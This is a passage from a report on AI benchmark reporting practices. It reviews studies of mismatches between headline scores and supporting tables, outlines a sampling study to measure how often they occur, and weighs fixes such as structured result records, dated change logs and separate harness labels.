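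The sample is random, which is rare in this field, but it comes from a narrow list. Türkoğlu started with 171 model designs in a widely used software library from the company Hugging Face. Eighty had no linked paper, and this excluded the least documented models. After further exclusions, 64 reports remained, and Türkoğlu randomly selected 40, in proportion to the number from each period. If sampling were the only source of error, the share of the 64 whose developers re-ran every comparison model would be between about 12% and 28%.

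The result doesn't extend to GPT-6 Astra, Claude or other closed models. Many of the reports are also old, with only 12 dating from 2025 or 2026. In four of those 12, the developers re-ran all comparison models.

Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, did the coding, and a third, from xAI, settled their disagreements. A program checked that every supporting quotation appeared in the report, but no person has checked whether the models interpreted the quotations correctly. On the three questions about comparison scores, agreement between the first two models ranged from 0.73 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

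### A study that would measure the frequency

Neither the Evaluation Cards study nor Türkoğlu's measures how often a headline figure contradicts the table beneath it. A headline can match or contradict its table regardless of how fully the score's settings are documented. Nobody has published an estimate of how often such mismatches occur, so there is no good evidence that they are either routine or rare.

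The missing study would list every model launch over a year, including those by small companies, and sample posts from the list at random. It should collect posts as companies publish them, starting on a set date, because archives of past posts are patchy and probably better for famous companies. A program would save each post, its tables and its system card every hour for the first two days, then every week. Weekly copies alone could have missed the halved hallucination rate in the Astra post, which OpenAI reversed within about 27 hours.

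Two coders would then work independently. Each would list the headline figures in a post before comparing each one with the supporting figures, looking for the five kinds of mismatch: display errors, overclaims, wrong descriptions of the test, unequal conditions, and differences between sources or over time. They would treat ordinary rounding as a match and note which company each mismatch favors.

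Even choosing which score to code needs careful rules. Angulo and colleagues told their coders to take the first capability score in the text of each document, and the coders still chose different benchmarks in 10 of 35 documents. Many of their other disagreements were about whether a category applied. Coders of launch posts should therefore practice on posts outside the sample and agree in advance on questions such as whether "best coding model" is a claim about one benchmark or all of them. The study should report how often the coders agreed before any differences were resolved.

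The study would also need to report mismatches both per post and per headline figure, because the same data can give very different rates. If each figure had an independent 1% chance of a mismatch, a post with 40 figures would have a 33% chance of containing at least one.

With 200 posts and a true rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. Posts from the same company tend to share a template and a publishing process, so the margin would be wider than that. If the sample had ten posts from each of 20 companies and the correlation between posts from the same company were 0.1, the margin would be about 6 points.

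Even this study would miss some mismatches. Coders can't see differences in test conditions that a company never disclosed, or the four unpublished runs behind a "best of five" score, so the study's figures for these kinds of mismatch would be minimums.

### Structured result records

A structured result record stores a score and its settings in a fixed format that software can read. If a company produced its charts, tables and headline numbers from the same record, it would avoid errors like the misdrawn bar in GPT-5's launch video. A rival that copied the score, as Google copied Astra's ExploitGym result, could copy the settings too.

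Records of each answer can expose faults that are not visible in a percentage score. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public evaluation project at Stanford, and compared the results with the official ones answer by answer. On one test, the official files contained only empty answers from the Pythia models, which had scored zero. In the new run, the same models gave answers and received low scores. On another test, the official and new runs used different examples.

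But a precise record can still be wrong. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a bug in their own testing software that recorded every failed script as a success, and their routine checks did not catch it. A record also would not correct a claim such as "the best model for software engineering", or reveal runs that the company never submitted.

The computing cost is small. Reuel and colleagues rebuild their whole database in under 20 minutes on a modest server. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the tests in the repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a good reason to share results. Staff time may be a larger expense than computing. Gilda and Gilda changed their record format 13 times in five weeks because they kept finding that they needed information they hadn't stored.

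Adoption is the weak point. The Evaluation Cards system has a field where developers can say whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, and in June 2026 it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The system was new, but this is a discouraging start for voluntary disclosure. Angulo and colleagues try to make disclosure easier with a form that accepts "unknown" as an answer, but they haven't yet tested it with the people who would fill it in. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, calls for studies of how much work such reports take and whether readers understand them.

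### Dated change logs

A change log records changes to scores after publication. In the strict version used by the repository behind Evaluation Cards, nobody can overwrite an accepted record, and contributors must handle an error through a separate correction or retraction. Had OpenAI followed that rule, each change to Astra's hallucination rate would have left a dated entry.

Keeping a change log takes little work, because a company already knows what it changed. The greater drawback may be harm to its reputation, as the reaction to Anthropic's Sonnet 5 chart suggests. Anthropic still keeps change logs for its system cards, so a large developer can do it.

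Gilda and Gilda would go further and give every score an expiry date, which could stop old results from circulating after a benchmark has become unreliable. But the date is hard to choose in advance. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro after an audit that no one setting an expiry date could have anticipated. Gilda and Gilda also acknowledge that a team could renew a score by rerunning the same test without improving it, and that they have not tested their proposals on a large scale.

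### Separate labels for each harness

Harness labels show when scores come from different test conditions. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an older model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU. The scores differ because they were produced with different harnesses, and the researchers' repository keeps both as valid results of different tests.

Reporting a second result, unlike adding a label, requires another run. ARC Prize's plan to list standard and company harnesses separately is therefore expensive for a model like Astra, whose two sets of runs at maximum effort cost about $43,000 together. Türkoğlu proposes that developers who can't re-run every rival model at least mark the scores they copied. Türkoğlu has no evidence yet that this would improve reports, but it requires no computing and would apply to at least 22 of the 40 reports in the sample.

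If OpenAI had labelled the harnesses in its ARC-AGI-3 row, readers would have seen that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in different ones. They would still have needed another run to learn how Sol performs in Astra's harness.
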